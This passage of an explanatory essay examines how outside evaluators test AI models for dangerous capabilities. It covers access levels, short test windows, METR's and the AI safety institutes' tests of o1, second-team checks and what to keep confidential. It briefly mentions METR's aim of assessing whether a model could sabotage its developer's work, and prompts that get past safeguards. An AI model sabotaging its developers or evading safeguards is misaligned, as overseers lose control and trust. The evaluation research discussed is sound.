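| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, sampling settings and the probability of each token | Also a detailed account of the developer's test methods | At least 20 | A better estimate of the most the model can do, including after fine-tuning |
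| AL3 | Also the model's internal workings and custom training methods | Also full test reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 | The most accurate estimate, with a better chance of finding hidden abilities and checking the developer's claims |

No outside evaluator appears to have had AL3 access to a closed model, so Charnock and colleagues base their expectations of its benefits on research on open models.

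Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might suit a minor update or a low-risk model, but outside evaluators have often had less than that. According to their January 2026 paper, evaluators had a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. No developer appeared to have given anyone more than the 20 business days in the EU's Code. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, build scaffolds for the model or rerun tests that went wrong. These findings come from public documents, so some evaluators may have had more generous private arrangements.

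Better access can make up for some of the lost time, provided the evaluator has enough time to use it. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a particular short answer, an evaluator needs about 3,000 samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can read the token probabilities can calculate the answer's probability directly.

Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, someone might leak or misuse a helpful-only version, and supervising evaluators takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks, for example by keeping the weights on their own servers and giving evaluators temporary accounts. If a test runs longer, the developer may also change the model before release, leaving the evaluators with results for an outdated version.

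### The test of o1

In 2024, METR tested OpenAI's o1 with a scaffold adapted to the model, and o1 performed about as well as people who had two hours for each task. METR did not consider this a good upper bound on what the model could do. The blogger thezvi quotes its reasons in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. Adapting the scaffold had already improved the results significantly, and METR thought about 70 percent of the remaining failures were spurious rather than real limits of the model.

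Suppose a model fails 60 of 100 tasks, and 42 of those failures (70 percent) are spurious. Fixing half of the spurious failures would raise the model's score from 40 to 61, and fixing all of them could raise it to 82. A reader who saw only the score of 40 would badly underestimate the model's abilities.

METR also didn't know which tool formats OpenAI had trained o1 to use, and some of the model's failures came from using its tools incorrectly. OpenAI could probably have explained the formats in a short document. METR had similar trouble with two earlier models, o1-preview and o1-mini. It found that they did no better than the best public model it had tested, but it couldn't confidently put an upper bound on their abilities.

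US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the American and British government institutes were then called, also had limited time with o1, and the version they tested used tools badly. They adjusted their scaffolds, but said that a longer test with more resources would have allowed clearer conclusions. They did describe their effort well. In the American hacking test, for example, each model had ten attempts at each of 40 tasks, with a limit of 100 messages per attempt. The institutes also disclosed that they had spent much less on the model than they would have paid a person to do the work.

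By late 2025 METR was trying to set the kind of upper bound it had been unable to set for o1. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated the most that OpenAI's models might be able to do over the following six months, based on its experience with earlier systems and the trend in the length of tasks that models can complete. Such an estimate lets evaluators conclude more from a short test, but it could be too low if progress speeds up. METR also said it might need to work much more closely with the developer to assess convincingly whether a model could sabotage the developer's work.

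### A second team

The strongest check on an evaluator's effort is to have another team try to get a higher score, as METR recommends. The second team should get the same model version and tasks, a stated budget, and preferably a reward for raising the score. It should start without the first team's notes, so that it doesn't adopt the same assumptions.

In the hospital example, the model completed 42 percent of the steps, and the developer added a margin of 7.5 points to get 49.5. If a second team got the model to complete 48 percent on the same budget, adding the same margin would give 55.5, just above the developer's limit of 55. The developer would then have to reconsider its decision to release the model.

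Two published cases come close to this kind of check. OpenAI gave o1 and o3 a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer to each question, and both scored 59 percent. Reed and colleagues report that SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later used a harder version in which the model must find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. SecureBio found an improvement from o1 to o3 that OpenAI's version had missed, but it did this by changing the test, not by getting the models to perform better.

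The other case is the joint test of o1. The American institute found that o1 solved 45 percent of its hacking tasks within ten attempts, compared with 35 percent for the best other model it tested. On the British institute's tasks for technical non-experts, o1 scored 79 percent and another model scored 90. At the next level of difficulty, o1 and the best other model both scored 46 percent. The institutes used different tasks and different scaffolds, so it isn't clear which caused the disagreement. They could have found out by running each other's tasks with their own scaffolds.

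A second team's failure is weaker evidence than its success would be, because both teams may share a blind spot, as the laboratories that tested Infineon's chips did. If the developer chooses and pays the second team, that team also has the same commercial reason to be lenient as a laboratory paid by its sponsor. A regulator could reduce both problems by choosing a second team that works differently from the first.

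### What to keep secret

A full account of a dangerous-capability test could help an attacker, because it might include prompts that get past a model's safeguards, a good dataset for fine-tuning, or the steps of a weapons protocol. McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave such details out of the public report if they give them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that party.

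This works best if developers publish the amount of effort and share the methods, such as prompts and datasets, only with the third party. An attacker gains very little from learning that six people worked for eight weeks with a limit of 50 million tokens, but readers need those figures to judge the test. Whether to publish the score curve is harder to decide, because it could show a criminal which model is worth paying for. But a criminal can get a rough idea by trying the models, while most readers have no other way to tell whether the evaluators stopped too early.

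Developers may also want to keep a valuable scaffold from competitors, and Reed and colleagues suggest the same arrangement for commercial secrets. Test questions need some protection too, since a future model might learn the answers in training. But publishing one example, with the name of any pathogen removed, would give readers a much better idea of what the test measures.

The third-party reviewer should state what it examined, how long it had, and who paid for the work. A statement that the elicitation "followed best practice" is weak evidence if the reviewer saw only a summary. Confidentiality agreements should cover the dangerous methods but let the reviewer report that the test was inadequate.
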